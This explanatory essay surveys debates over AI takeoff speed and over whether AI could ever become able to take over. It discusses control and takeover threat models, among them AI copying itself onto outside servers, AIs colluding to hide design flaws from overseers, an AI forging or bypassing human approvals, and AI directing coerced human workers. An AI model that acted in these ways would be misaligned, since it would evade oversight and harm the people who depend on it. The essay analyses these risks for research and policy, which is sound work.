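# Takeoff speed and the doubt that AI will ever be able to take over

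## What takeoff speed and takeover-capable AI mean

Takeoff speed is how quickly artificial intelligence moves from roughly human-level ability to ability far beyond it. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have argued about it for more than a decade, mostly because they worry about losing control of AI. If the change takes a weekend, nobody will have time to find out what has gone wrong, but people probably will if it takes thirty years. Takeoff speed matters for this reason only if some AI will eventually be able to take control from humanity.

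Takeoff speed can matter even without a takeover. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is about what happens if AI begins to do the research that improves AI, so that progress accelerates rapidly (an "intelligence explosion"). Governments would then have to settle matters such as the rights of digital beings and the ownership of resources in space much faster than human institutions normally work. That could go badly even if the AI were perfectly obedient. Still, most of the concern about speed is about takeover, and how much of that concern is justified depends on whether AI ever becomes able to take over, and at what point in the takeoff.

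### Takeover-capable AI

An AI is takeover-capable if it could seize control and nothing human institutions could plausibly do within a few months would stop it. For example, an AI secretly running copies of itself on its developer's servers is not yet takeover-capable if a government could order the company to tighten its security and this would defeat the attempt. Delaying the takeover counts as stopping it, since few measures against a determined opponent work forever. Some writers also count AI that would let a group of humans seize power almost at once, because institutions would again be too late to stop them.

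An AI could be able to take over without wanting to. AI is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend, and a misaligned AI may or may not seek power. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, separated these questions by splitting the case for worry into six premises: that building powerful AI agents will become feasible by 2070, that there will be strong incentives to build them, that aligned ones will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy, that some misaligned ones will seek power over humans, that this will grow into the full disempowerment of humanity, and that such disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. He gave each premise a rough probability and arrived at about 5% for all six together. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) also treats misalignment,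 power-seeking and disempowerment as separate claims. So a person can believe that misaligned AI will be common and that some of it will seek power, but still deny that any of it will be able to take over.

The "it" in the definition need not be a single machine. Humans decide where chimpanzees can live, although no one human rules the world and human groups compete with each other. Many AIs could have the same kind of power over people. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, an essay that maps positions in the debate, suggests that most parties expect a world with many AIs. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Robin Hanson, an economist, both expect many comparably powerful systems, as does the typical sceptic. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, expects one or a few to pull ahead of the rest.

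The takeover threshold is the level of capability at which AI becomes takeover-capable. It depends on the defences and rival systems that exist at the time, so it is not a fixed level of intelligence.

### Four measures of takeoff speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, used the calendar. He asked how long it would take to get from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, and, as the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* reports, he called the takeoff slow if the answer was decades or centuries, moderate if it was months or years, and fast if it was minutes to days. His model of the process is a single equation:

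rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making an AI system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first humans supply the effort. Past the point Bostrom called crossover, the AI supplies most of it, so effort grows as intelligence grows. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls, intelligence grows even faster. Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not rule out a slow one.

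The guide's author was not persuaded that crossover would come soon, and used Google as an example. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spend perhaps 0.5% of their working hours searching, it saves 0.05% of their time, so its next improvement comes hardly any sooner. This kind of feedback stays small until a tool does a large part of its maker's work.

The start and end of Bostrom's interval are hard to identify, because an AI may outperform every expert at one task and fail at another that any office worker can do. In 2018, Christiano proposed using economic growth instead. By his test, a takeoff is slow if world output completes a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling begins. Even that four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with the usual 3% or so, and the whole takeoff could still be short enough to count as moderate in Bostrom's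 terms.

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* applies Christiano's test to estimates of past world output, using longer periods. It found two apparent cases, both prehistoric or nearly so, in which output doubled over some period before it had ever doubled over one four times as long. Output doubled in the thousand years from 4000 BC, though it had never before doubled within four thousand years. It also seems to have doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of farming, without an earlier doubling within 24,000 years. The industrial revolution was not one of the cases. History therefore favours slow takeoffs, though estimates of Stone Age output may be unreliable.

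Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), written for the funder Open Philanthropy, measures capability directly. It defines takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by their value, and AI that could do all of them as well as a human professional. Davidson's best guess was that training the second kind of AI would take 10,000 times as much "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) as training the first. He thought effective compute would probably grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff and might grow a hundredfold. The 10,000-fold gap would take a little under six years to close at the slower rate and two years at the faster one.

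Assuming that AI able to do all cognitive tasks arrives by 2100, Davidson gave a 10% chance to a takeoff of under three months, 25% to under a year, 50% to under three years and 80% to under ten years. He warned that these numbers were not robust. They also depend on which tasks are counted. If takeoff is measured by tasks in AI research alone, the chance that it takes under a year drops from 25% to 10%. This is because he expected AI research to automate early. By the time AI could do a fifth of the economy's work, it would already be doing more than a fifth of the work of improving AI, so the economy-wide measure starts when the automation of AI research is already under way.

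Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, measures takeoff speed by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields, and asks how many years of progress, at the human pace of the past two decades, the fields will then make in each calendar year. On a fast view, little changes in the physical world during the months in which AI is improving AI, and then centuries of progress arrive within months, weeks or even days. On a slow view, AI must first automate the factories and the rest of its own supply chain, so the signs appear earlier and the world becomes unrecognisable over some years. Cotra suspects that most sceptics about AI risk expect a number not far above one, and she attributes much of the wider disagreement about AI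 to this difference in expectations. Unlike Bostrom's measure, hers also works for people who think there will be no takeoff at all.

### A takeoff both slow and fast

The same events can be a fast takeoff by one of these measures and a slow one by another. *a slow takeoff might still look fast* illustrates this by dividing the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. In an example with invented numbers, AI goes from 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them over six years, twice Davidson's median. Businesses adopt it hesitantly, and its output starts at $6.4 billion a year and grows fivefold every year, while the human economy stays at $100 trillion.

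For most of that time, AI adds very little to world output. Four years before the first year in which output doubles, AI is producing about $53 billion and the total is barely above $100 trillion. When the doubling year begins, AI is producing about $33 trillion and the total is $133 trillion. Twelve months later, the total is $267 trillion. Output grew by only a third in the four years before the doubling year, so the takeoff is fast by Christiano's test, even though AI's abilities took six years to develop and its output grew at the same steady rate throughout.

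If AI output triples each year instead, the takeoff counts as slow. The one-year doubling then starts when AI output equals human output. By that point the economy has nearly doubled over the previous four years, and a little ordinary growth in the human part completes the doubling. Christiano worked out this dividing line in a reply to the essay. He raised his probability of a fast takeoff, by his own test, from 30% to 40–50%, but added that nearly all of it lay in cases close to the line. Two people who disagree about whether takeoff will be "fast" may therefore be imagining almost the same future.

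A worse problem with economic measures is that anyone watching only output might see the danger of takeover late or not at all. Davidson separated the growth of AI's capabilities from the growth of its impact. If AI is aligned, he expected impact to lag, with capabilities taking about three years and businesses taking about ten to go from using AI in 20% of tasks to using it in more than 95%. If AI is misaligned, he thought the impact could come very suddenly, when AIs collectively realise that they can disempower humanity and try to. He gave about a 15% chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy when AI able to disempower humanity first exists.

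### Speed, timelines and continuity

A timeline is the time from today to some milestone, such as human-level AI, while takeoff speed is how fast AI improves around and after that milestone. AI could reach human level in 2060 and far surpass it within a week, or reach it next year and take decades to go that far beyond it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, treat timelines and takeoff speed as separate points of disagreement. In the timelines they collected in early 2026, prediction markets and models based on computing power centred on the 2030s, some leaders of AI companies spoke of one to four years, and a 2023 survey of AI researchers had a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task.

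Timelines and takeoff speed may still be correlated, though writers disagree about the direction. Davidson lowered his median estimate of the computation needed to train fully capable AI from 10^36 operations to 10^31, which brings the milestone closer, and his estimated chance of a takeoff in under a year rose from about 25% to 40%. Cotra also thinks slower takeoff probably goes with longer timelines. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues instead that a slow takeoff is more likely if AGI (AI of general human-level ability) comes soon, and adds that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it. Whichever is right, a short timeline alone is poor evidence of a fast takeoff.

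People also confuse speed with continuity, which is whether progress is smooth or comes in jumps. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates the difference with the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous, since each point is about as high as the point a millimetre away, but still very steep. Davidson put about 15% on a takeoff of under a year even if there are no jumps. According to *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, Hanson expects neither a sudden jump in capability nor an intelligence explosion, but still expects the economy to double every few weeks or months.

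If progress jumps, there will be no slightly weaker AI from which people can learn what the dangerous one will be like. If progress is smooth but fast, there will be a weaker AI, but people will have very little time to study it.

### Warnings and the three possibilities

Much of the hope people place in a slow takeoff rests on what they would do with the time. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave three reasons for this hope. First, safety researchers would know much better what kind of AI they faced, which could make their work several times more valuable. Second, concern would spread through society, as it has with climate change, and might bring perhaps hundreds of times as much work on the problem as before. Third, competitors would have time to catch up, so many AI systems would probably share power. This would keep the balance of power closer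 to the existing one and make the outcome depend less on any single system, though they were not sure such a world would be better overall. The extra research and public concern will come only if people notice the danger during the takeoff and act on it.

A warning shot is a visible incident that reveals a dangerous tendency in AI while humans can still respond. For example, an AI might copy itself to outside servers, and its developers might find and delete the copies. Correction means noticing dangerous behaviour and changing course enough to prevent a catastrophe, which takes much more than deleting the copies. The warning period is the time between the first clear warning shots and the arrival of takeover-capable AI. None of the four measures of takeoff speed measures the length of this period. A ten-year takeoff could have a warning period of six months if AI crossed the takeover threshold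 near the start or behaved well until shortly before crossing it.

The argument then depends on how capable AI must be to take over, and there are three possibilities. AI may never be able to take over, whatever else it learns to do. It may be able to only at very high capability, after a long period in which AI far more capable than today's still could not defeat human institutions. Or it may be able to early, around human level or even while it is still worse than people at many things.

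Davidson expected AI to be able to do more than 60% of cognitive tasks, and probably more than 85%, before it could disempower humanity, which puts the threshold well into the takeoff as he measured it. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree widely about when AI will have a related ability, to sustain itself and go on multiplying if every human died. Cotra thinks this is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it may never come.

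## The view that takeover-capable AI will never be built

Hardly anyone claims to have proved that an AI takeover is impossible. People who think it will never happen usually expect some obstacle to stop even very clever AI from gaining control. Some think the world is too slow and unpredictable for intelligence to bring that much power. Some expect that powerful AIs will never join forces, and others expect that people using AI will stay stronger than AI acting alone.

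### Limits outside the AI

In April 2025 two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published the essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to matter about as much as the industrial revolution did. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to change the world as electricity did, through products, habits and institutions that take decades to adjust. Factory owners first tried replacing the steam engine with an electric generator, which did not work. Owners took 40 years to learn that electric power can go anywhere in a building, and to rearrange factories around the assembly line.

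Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt about superintelligence starts from the difference between intelligence and power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. An AI might become more intelligent inside a laboratory, but its power also depends on the world outside. They write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that many of the limits on that power "are (and should be) external to those systems", so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan gives the example of medicine. The hard part of developing a treatment is the clinical trial, which often needs thousands of people and 10 to 15 years. Other tasks have a limit in principle. Nobody will ever predict the weather precisely a year ahead, because tiny differences in the atmosphere today grow into large ones later.

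Narayanan thinks that a surprising number of tasks resemble weather prediction and that people are already close to the limit in them. In their original essay, he and Kapoor named two such tasks, forecasting events such as elections and persuading people to act against their own interests. They predicted that AI will not do meaningfully better at either than trained teams of people with simple tools. Both skills would be very useful in a takeover. Narayanan also doubts that AI is close to human creativity, but the argument about outside limits does not depend on this.

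Slow adoption, however, gives little protection against a takeover. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) point out in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. They had human attackers in mind, but an AI acting against its own developers would not have to wait either. Their case against takeover therefore depends on people's ability to control AI. They think this is not especially hard, and that people can do it without first solving alignment, by auditing and monitoring AI systems and giving each one only the access its task requires.

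### The limits of long-term planning

In 2022 two other computer scientists, Barak and Edelman, argued in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that AI's limit would be strategy. They expected AI to surpass today's humans at software engineering, hacking and parts of science within a few decades. But taking over the world also requires a plan that runs for years and involves enormous numbers of people. They argued that extra intelligence helps least with such plans, because outcomes become more uncertain the further ahead anyone predicts, until the best model does no better than a rule of thumb.

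They found some support in Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance tests. Doctors averaged 7.4, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees 6.7, members of parliament 6.4 and mayors 6.2. The chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors. If the ability to process information were enough to make people good at running large organisations, we would expect their leaders to come from the very top of the range. But these scores only compare humans with each other, so they are weak evidence about an AI far outside the human range.

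Barak and Edelman also thought that long-term planning would be hard to teach. In reinforcement learning, an AI tries actions and receives a reward when they turn out well. Suppose the reward comes only at the end of a task and every step carries a 1% risk of a dead end. The AI will reach the reward in about 37% of its attempts at a hundred-step task but only about one in 23,000 attempts at a thousand-step task, so the longer task will give it almost nothing to learn from.

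They therefore expected developers to train AI mostly on short tasks, and saw little reason for such AI to acquire long-term goals. An AI that predicts the next word could make its later predictions easier by writing "blah" over and over, since after ten or so the next "blah" is nearly certain. The language model GPT-3 did not do this. Its training rewarded each prediction separately, so it did not reward making a few bad predictions to get many good ones later.

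They accept, for the sake of argument, that somebody will build a powerful AI with long-term goals. But they deny that it would have a large advantage over people who have AI for short-term work, such as engineering and computer security.

The point about training has held up less well than the rest. In 2022 reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games. Smith (2026), in *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, considers it the most important advance behind AI that writes working software from start to finish, a development he did not foresee in 2023. A computer can test a program quickly but cannot test a ten-year political strategy, so training may still be an obstacle, but at longer time horizons than before. One reader of Barak and Edelman's essay also commented that an AI needs only one long-term plan that works, whereas Barak and Edelman would have to show that no such plan gives it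 a significant advantage.

### Where the ceiling might be

In 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario with a very fast takeoff, published a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. Its members agreed that some tasks have a limit beyond which nobody can improve, but they saw no reason for that limit to lie at the level of the best humans. In forecasting, for example, someone looking for the human limit in 1980 would have settled on professional pundits. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began the formal study of political forecasting around 1985 and later identified a small group of "superforecasters" who beat the previous best. Around 2015 the forecasting site Metaculus found better ways to combine many people's predictions.

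Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they had never meant a fixed limit. Better data and tools, including AI, improve human forecasters too. They claim that forecasting differs from chess, where a lot of computation gives a machine a decisive advantage.

Barak and Edelman may be right about forecasting, but a takeover might not depend on it. For AI never to become powerful enough to take over, its abilities would have to be limited in every field through which it could gain control. An AI no better than people at predicting elections might still be far better at breaking into computers, as Barak and Edelman themselves expect.

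The two sides also disagree about how long control can last. The AI Futures Project values control while AI is close to human level, because it gives people more time. After that, its members expect the problem to resemble defence against a foreign intelligence service more than ordinary computer security. A good password will stop most criminals but not a determined state agency. The CIA presumably has excellent computer security, yet it still has to worry that its own employees are spying for Russia. Members of the AI Futures Project argue that people would similarly have to care about a superintelligent AI's goals.

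### Many AIs that never act as one

In his 2022 essay *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion*, K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, accepts that superintelligent systems may exist but argues that people can prevent them from uniting. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he says that successful collusion tends to get harder as the number of AIs grows and as their knowledge, abilities and roles become more varied and more adversarial.

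Suppose one AI designs a power station, and several others, built by different developers, are rewarded for finding faults in the design. To hide a dangerous flaw, all of them would have to collude, and any one of them could expose it. Drexler thinks people would want arrangements like this for practical reasons anyway. If he is right, there could be AIs that would be able to take over if they acted together, but never do.

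Yudkowsky does not think designers can rely on this. If twenty AIs are all much cleverer than their designers, and all would do better by cooperating than by betraying each other, they may well find a way to cooperate that the designers did not think of. He accepts that some possible group of twenty would include a traitor, but he sees getting anything useful for humanity out of the betrayal as another problem.

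Neither side has proof, and much depends on how the AIs are arranged. Two AIs debating before a human judge could probably settle on a joint strategy more easily than hundreds with different training and different information. A thousand copies of one model would lack that variety. Drexler's argument also concerns what people can arrange. To conclude "never" from it, one must assume that everyone with such systems will arrange them safely and keep doing so.

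### People with AI against AI alone

Also in 2022, Katja Grace of AI Impacts published *Counterarguments to the Basic AI X-Risk Case*, a list of gaps in the usual argument for catastrophe. One gap is that people compare future AI with today's humans, when its rivals would be humans with the best tools of the time. An AI that made pictures on its own would have been much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of late 2022 with an image generator. Grace also questioned whether an AI cleverer than any one person would be more powerful than humanity, since humans get most of their power from sharing knowledge and working together.

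Barak and Edelman make the same point about Newton, who may have been no cleverer than Archimedes but had many more discoveries to build on. They doubt that a company staffed entirely by AI would have much of an advantage over a competitor with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers. Narayanan describes a race between people who use AI and AI acting alone, in which each improvement in AI also helps the people.

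Chess is an awkward precedent for all of them. In the 1990s and 2000s, a human and a chess program playing as a team consistently beat programs playing alone. Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, a much stronger program, arrived, presumably because the human no longer adds anything. They would reply that chess is far more predictable than politics or business. But if human executives ever become the slowest part of a company, its competitors will gain by doing without them. The AI Futures Project expects the boldest adopters, chiefly AI companies, governments and armed forces, to set the pace.

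Narayanan thinks a world in which AI owns and runs companies would already be dystopian, even if the AI were aligned. He wants laws and politics to prevent it, and he does not assume that people will win the race without trying.

People with AI also need to be able to trust it. If the AI that guards a power grid would side with an AI attacking the grid, the people using it have no advantage. Grace's comparison therefore depends on something like Drexler's claim about collusion.

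### Catastrophe without takeover

If AI will never be able to take over, takeoff speed has no effect on the risk of takeover, but it would still affect other dangers.

Noah Smith, an economist and blogger, has remarked that a "genie", which grants the wishes of whoever commands it, may be more dangerous than a "god", which has purposes of its own. He most fears a terrorist who removes the safeguards from a nearly state-of-the-art AI and has it design a hundred viruses, each ten times as contagious as Covid and fatal to 90% of those it infects. The terrorist then has the AI break into automated laboratories and produce them. In this scenario the AI never seeks power and nobody takes control. Smith does not know whether such an attack is possible.

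The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) thinks that people often overlook dangers of this sort because they are arguing about takeover. Many find it implausible that an AI would escape control and conclude that there is no existential risk. Nielsen considers this a mistake because the basic danger is the power that superintelligence would give to whoever uses it, including the ability to create dangerous technologies more easily.

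An accident could also be catastrophic. Smith expects AI to write nearly all the software in tractors, harvesters and food factories soon. If that software stopped working ten years from now, there might be too few programmers left to repair it before people began to starve. He cites an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which software developers learned a new programming tool. Those who had AI assistance scored 17% lower than the others on a quiz about what they had just done. Still, he ranks this danger below bioterrorism, because competing companies make AI and people could probably use another company's AI to fix the fault.

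Speed matters here because defences take time to build. To protect against misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor would strengthen society's defences, for example by screening orders for synthetic biology and finding weak points in the computer systems of hospitals and power grids. They think restricting access to AI would help much less, because they estimate that publicly available AI is at most a few months behind the best. But their programme needs new laws, money and cooperation between agencies, and they admit the US government is bad at all of this. The more AI improves in those few months, the more dangerous it will be when the public can use it, and the defences may hardly have changed by then.

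Institutions could also fail because too much changes at once. Cotra sees a case for slowing AI down if it would give people even a year or two to adjust to the technology of 2100 before they had to deal with that of 2200.

### Never, or not soon

Few of the sceptics hold that takeover will always be impossible. Narayanan and Kapoor say they do not expect AI progress to stop at the world they describe, and that they do not know what comes after it. They compare themselves to people at the start of the industrial revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but not for computers. They also call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction", so whether it proves right depends partly on what people choose to do.

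*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by the two sides published in Asterisk, comes closer to giving a date. In it, the *AI as Normal Technology* side accepts that its view will have failed or stopped being useful if "strong AGI" is developed and deployed within the next decade. If strong AGI comes more gradually, that side thinks its view may remain helpful along the way, but considers the endpoint too distant to foresee or plan for.

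Some of the evidence for their view is about present AI. Narayanan and his colleagues tested AI agents that the leading companies had released over about two years. The agents' accuracy rose dramatically, but their reliability, which includes succeeding at the same task every time and coping with small changes, rose by only five or ten percentage points. An unreliable AI would be bad at conspiring, but Narayanan hopes that reliability will keep improving. He also accepts that in "some distant future" people may no longer be able to stay ahead of AI.

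Smith is even further from saying "never". He thinks a robot takeover is some way off, because robotics is rudimentary and AI will need human hands for years. But he has always expected something posthuman to replace humanity eventually, and he hopes that very advanced AI will prefer peaceful coexistence. Grace was pointing out gaps in an argument, and a person can accept all of them and still think the risk is considerable.

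A study by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), shows how much the time horizon can matter. It brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI, with specialists in the concerned group and mostly superforecasters in the sceptical one. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%, and the concerned group's was 20%. The sceptics put the chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%.

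The sceptics' estimate rose 250-fold, partly because of the longer horizon and partly because the thousand-year question also covered outcomes short of existential catastrophe, such as a major fall in population or very low wellbeing. Neither question was specifically about takeover, and the forecasts are older than most of the AI now in use. Even so, people who give severe harm a 30% chance do not believe that AI will stay harmless forever.

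Believing that takeover-capable AI is far off has different practical consequences from believing that it will never be built. The AI Futures Project guesses from the comparison with the industrial revolution that Narayanan and Kapoor expect a delay of perhaps 50 to 100 years. Its members would want some preparation even then, and they cite antibiotic resistance and housing shortages as problems that earlier generations could have made much smaller by acting decades ahead.

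### Doubt about takeover as a belief about speed

Cotra recalls that a decade ago, people argued about whether AGI might be twenty years away or more than a century. Now even many people who are not very worried about extinction expect AGI within five or ten years. She suspects they stay calm because they expect no takeoff at all, and think AI would speed up physical technology only a little or merely keep its progress from slowing down.

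With that expectation, a takeover seems far-fetched, because a country whose AI was six months ahead of everyone else's would have only slightly better weapons. But if six months of AI progress brought centuries of progress in weapons, that country would probably have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let it impose its will on all others. A misaligned AI with such technology could be equally hard to resist.

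Cotra is guessing at other people's reasons and has no survey to support the guess. But one can check individual cases by asking what a sceptic would say if AI did bring a century of technical progress in one year. Drexler's argument would still apply, since it assumes superintelligence from the start. Barak and Edelman could still argue that elaborate long-term plans fail in a chaotic world, but it would be harder to believe that people could keep up, because they would have little time to learn to use each new tool before the next arrived.

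Narayanan and Kapoor would have to change their minds the most if takeoff were fast. Narayanan defends their framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one caused by AI improving itself, and they do not look further ahead because they reject a fast takeoff. A sceptic in this position cannot use the belief that takeover will never be possible to dismiss the question of takeoff speed, because that belief depends on takeoff being slow.

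## The view that takeover needs very high capability

Someone who expects AI to be able to take over eventually may still think that doing so would require far more than human-level ability. Even an AI that was better than people at most kinds of thinking might depend on human workers for its electricity and chips. It might have little physical power of its own, and its opponents would have AI too. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues instead that AIs of roughly human ability could win by outnumbering people.

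### Living without human labour

In January 2026 Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone, meaning AI that could keep multiplying if every human died. Her definition includes the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support the AI.

To survive, the AIs would need robots to repair power stations and data centres. For a while, they could run more copies on the same chips by making their software more efficient. After that, they would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build facilities to house and power them. Over longer periods, they would need to replace materials that ran out and protect themselves from dangers such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks this would take them well beyond present human science.

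If people died while they still did most of the maintenance on power stations, even very clever AIs might struggle to build enough robots before the grid failed. Cotra expects the AI industry to automate itself within a couple of years of being able to, because it is lightly regulated and keen on new technology. She thinks self-sufficient AI could exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

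In his debate with Cotra, Lee gives a median estimate of 50 years and less than a 10% chance to anything under 20. He notes that robot hands are still much worse than human ones, and that a robot is of little use if it has to go back to the factory every week. Six years ago he saw delivery robots that worked well and seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. He also thinks that much of the knowledge needed to run a chip factory is in its workers' heads. If those workers all vanished and left only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production.

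Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this work before then, because automating it is profitable, and that more intelligent AI will learn faster by trial and error. AI might also do without humanoid robots if it could design tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that AI might manage something like this, but suspects it would take decades. His examples come from businesses that had to earn a profit, so they are better evidence about how robots ordinarily spread than about what a far more capable AI could build.

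An AI would need to be self-sufficient to survive after killing everyone, but it might not need to be self-sufficient to take over, because rulers can depend on the people they rule. Cotra thinks AI could plausibly keep firm control of the world while people still did essential physical work. Lee can imagine an AI directing workers through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, although he hopes the workers would refuse.

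The takeover threshold therefore falls as AI needs fewer human workers, even if AI becomes no more intelligent. Cotra guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions of people to sustain it, and they could bring it down by stopping work. An AI that needed only a few thousand might manage with a small group it had coerced or won over. Lee doubts that the number will fall that low while robots still need human help, because work such as mining in Chile needs people on site.

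### Research before physical power

A later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra's newsletter, describes three stages by which AI could replace people in an industry. AI is "adequate" when it can get anything done there without humans, however badly. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people would. It reaches "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left, as in chess. Farm machinery has greatly raised harvests but is not yet adequate in this sense, because no crops would grow if all the farmers stopped work.

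Cotra expects AI to be adequate at AI research within a couple of years. She expects it to reach parity about two years later and supremacy within another year. Supremacy in AI production, which includes chips, factories and power stations, would come later, because somebody must first build the robots and put them to work. By then, she writes, every country would rely on a fully automated military and takeover would be "trivial" for AI.

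Takeover would probably become possible some time before it became trivial. But Cotra expects AI to do most AI research before it runs much of the physical world. If she is right and takeover requires physical power, there will be a period when AIs are outstanding researchers but still cannot seize control. Defenders with trustworthy AI of similar ability could lengthen that period.

### A model of discovery by experiment

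An AI without physical power might try to invent a technology that would give it some. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) used a computer simulation to study how far intelligence would speed up such an invention.

In the simulation, an agent tries to improve its technology by testing hypotheses one at a time. There are 100 real hypotheses, some of which would help, and the harder scenarios also include up to 900 others that lead nowhere. The agent can test some hypotheses only after confirming others. Every test takes a fixed time, whether or not it succeeds.

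Luuk represents intelligence by a number, β, between 0 and 1. With probability β the agent picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction r of the available hypotheses would help, the chance of picking a helpful one is:

β + (1 − β) × r

Luuk sets β at 0.1 for an ordinary agent and 0.9 for a superintelligent one. If 5% of the hypotheses would help, the ordinary agent picks a helpful one 14.5% of the time and the superintelligent agent does so 90.5% of the time, which makes it about six times as fast. If every hypothesis would help, the two agents are equally fast. As helpful hypotheses become very rare, the ratio of their speeds approaches 9 (0.9 / 0.1).

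The table gives the average time each agent took to make all the discoveries it could, in the simulation's own units.

| Scenario | Ordinary agent | Superintelligent agent | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: most knowledge already exists, no useless hypotheses added | 22 | 12 | 1.8 |
| Most knowledge exists, three useless hypotheses added for each real one | 98 | 13 | 7.5 |
| Digital: little knowledge, nine useless hypotheses added for each real one | 90 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
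| Digital, with compulsory approvals | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical: like the first digital scenario, but each test takes 100 times as long | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical, with compulsory approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

In the easy scenario, intelligence brings only a 1.8-fold speed-up, because random choices often succeed. In the physical scenario, intelligence brings almost the full ninefold speed-up, but the superintelligent agent still takes about 93 times as long as in the digital scenario.

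Luuk concludes that the uncertainty that makes intelligence useful also limits what it can do, which is a problem for the argument for a fast takeoff. Nobody knows in advance which hypotheses are right, so even a very intelligent agent has to wait for the tests. He therefore expects a superintelligent AI to need months or years for major physical inventions.

The ninefold limit is not evidence about real AI, because it follows from the two values of β that Luuk chose, and nobody knows what value would describe a human scientist. When he gave the weaker agent a β of 0.009, the limit rose to 100-fold and the speed-up in the physical scenario rose to 55-fold.

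The assumption that each test takes a fixed time is also doubtful. Luuk calls it the model's strongest structural commitment, and he accepts that a better instrument, once built and checked, could make later tests much faster. Real experiments can also settle many hypotheses at once. To find one contaminated sample among 1,024, a laboratory would need about 500 tests on average if it tested them one at a time. It would need ten if it mixed material from half the samples, tested the mixture, and kept halving the group that contains the contamination. Luuk answers that the best agent in his simulation already wastes almost no tests, but even that agent has to test hypotheses one at a time.

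An AI with many laboratories could run tests in parallel. Luuk replies that this does not shorten a single long test, and that many discoveries depend on earlier ones. He is right about long tests such as a ten-year drug trial, but his reply is weaker when an invention needs thousands of short, independent tests.

In the simulation, all the agents also end up with about the same discoveries, so intelligence affects only how soon they make them. This assumption may matter more, because a real AI might think of something that people would never have tested.

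Luuk accepts that his argument is weakest in digital domains, where tests run at the speed of computers. Requiring human approval would help there, and in the simulation it slows the superintelligent agent more than the ordinary one. But the simulated agents can't forge or bypass an approval, whereas an AI that was good at hacking might.

The argument gives a reason to doubt that an AI could invent a new physical weapon over a weekend if the invention required long tests, but a weaker reason to think that the AI would lose. An AI that needed one year for work that took its opponents nearly nine could gain an enormous lead without being fast in absolute terms, depending on how good its opponents' AI was.

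### Using AI before it can take over

If the threshold is high, people will have very capable AI for some time before any AI can take over. Carlsmith's 2025 essay *AI for AI safety* describes a "sweet spot", a range of capability in which AI could greatly improve safety but, given the precautions people have taken, could not disempower humanity. In this range AI could do alignment research, make software more secure, watch for rogue AIs and help governments check that others are keeping agreements.

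Carlsmith thinks this help may be essential because AI will also speed up the development of more capable AI. If safety research still depends on human labour when other AI research does not, he expects AI to become too capable to control quite soon, unless people slow its development. He wants AI to improve safety fast enough to keep ahead of the danger, or to help people slow that development.

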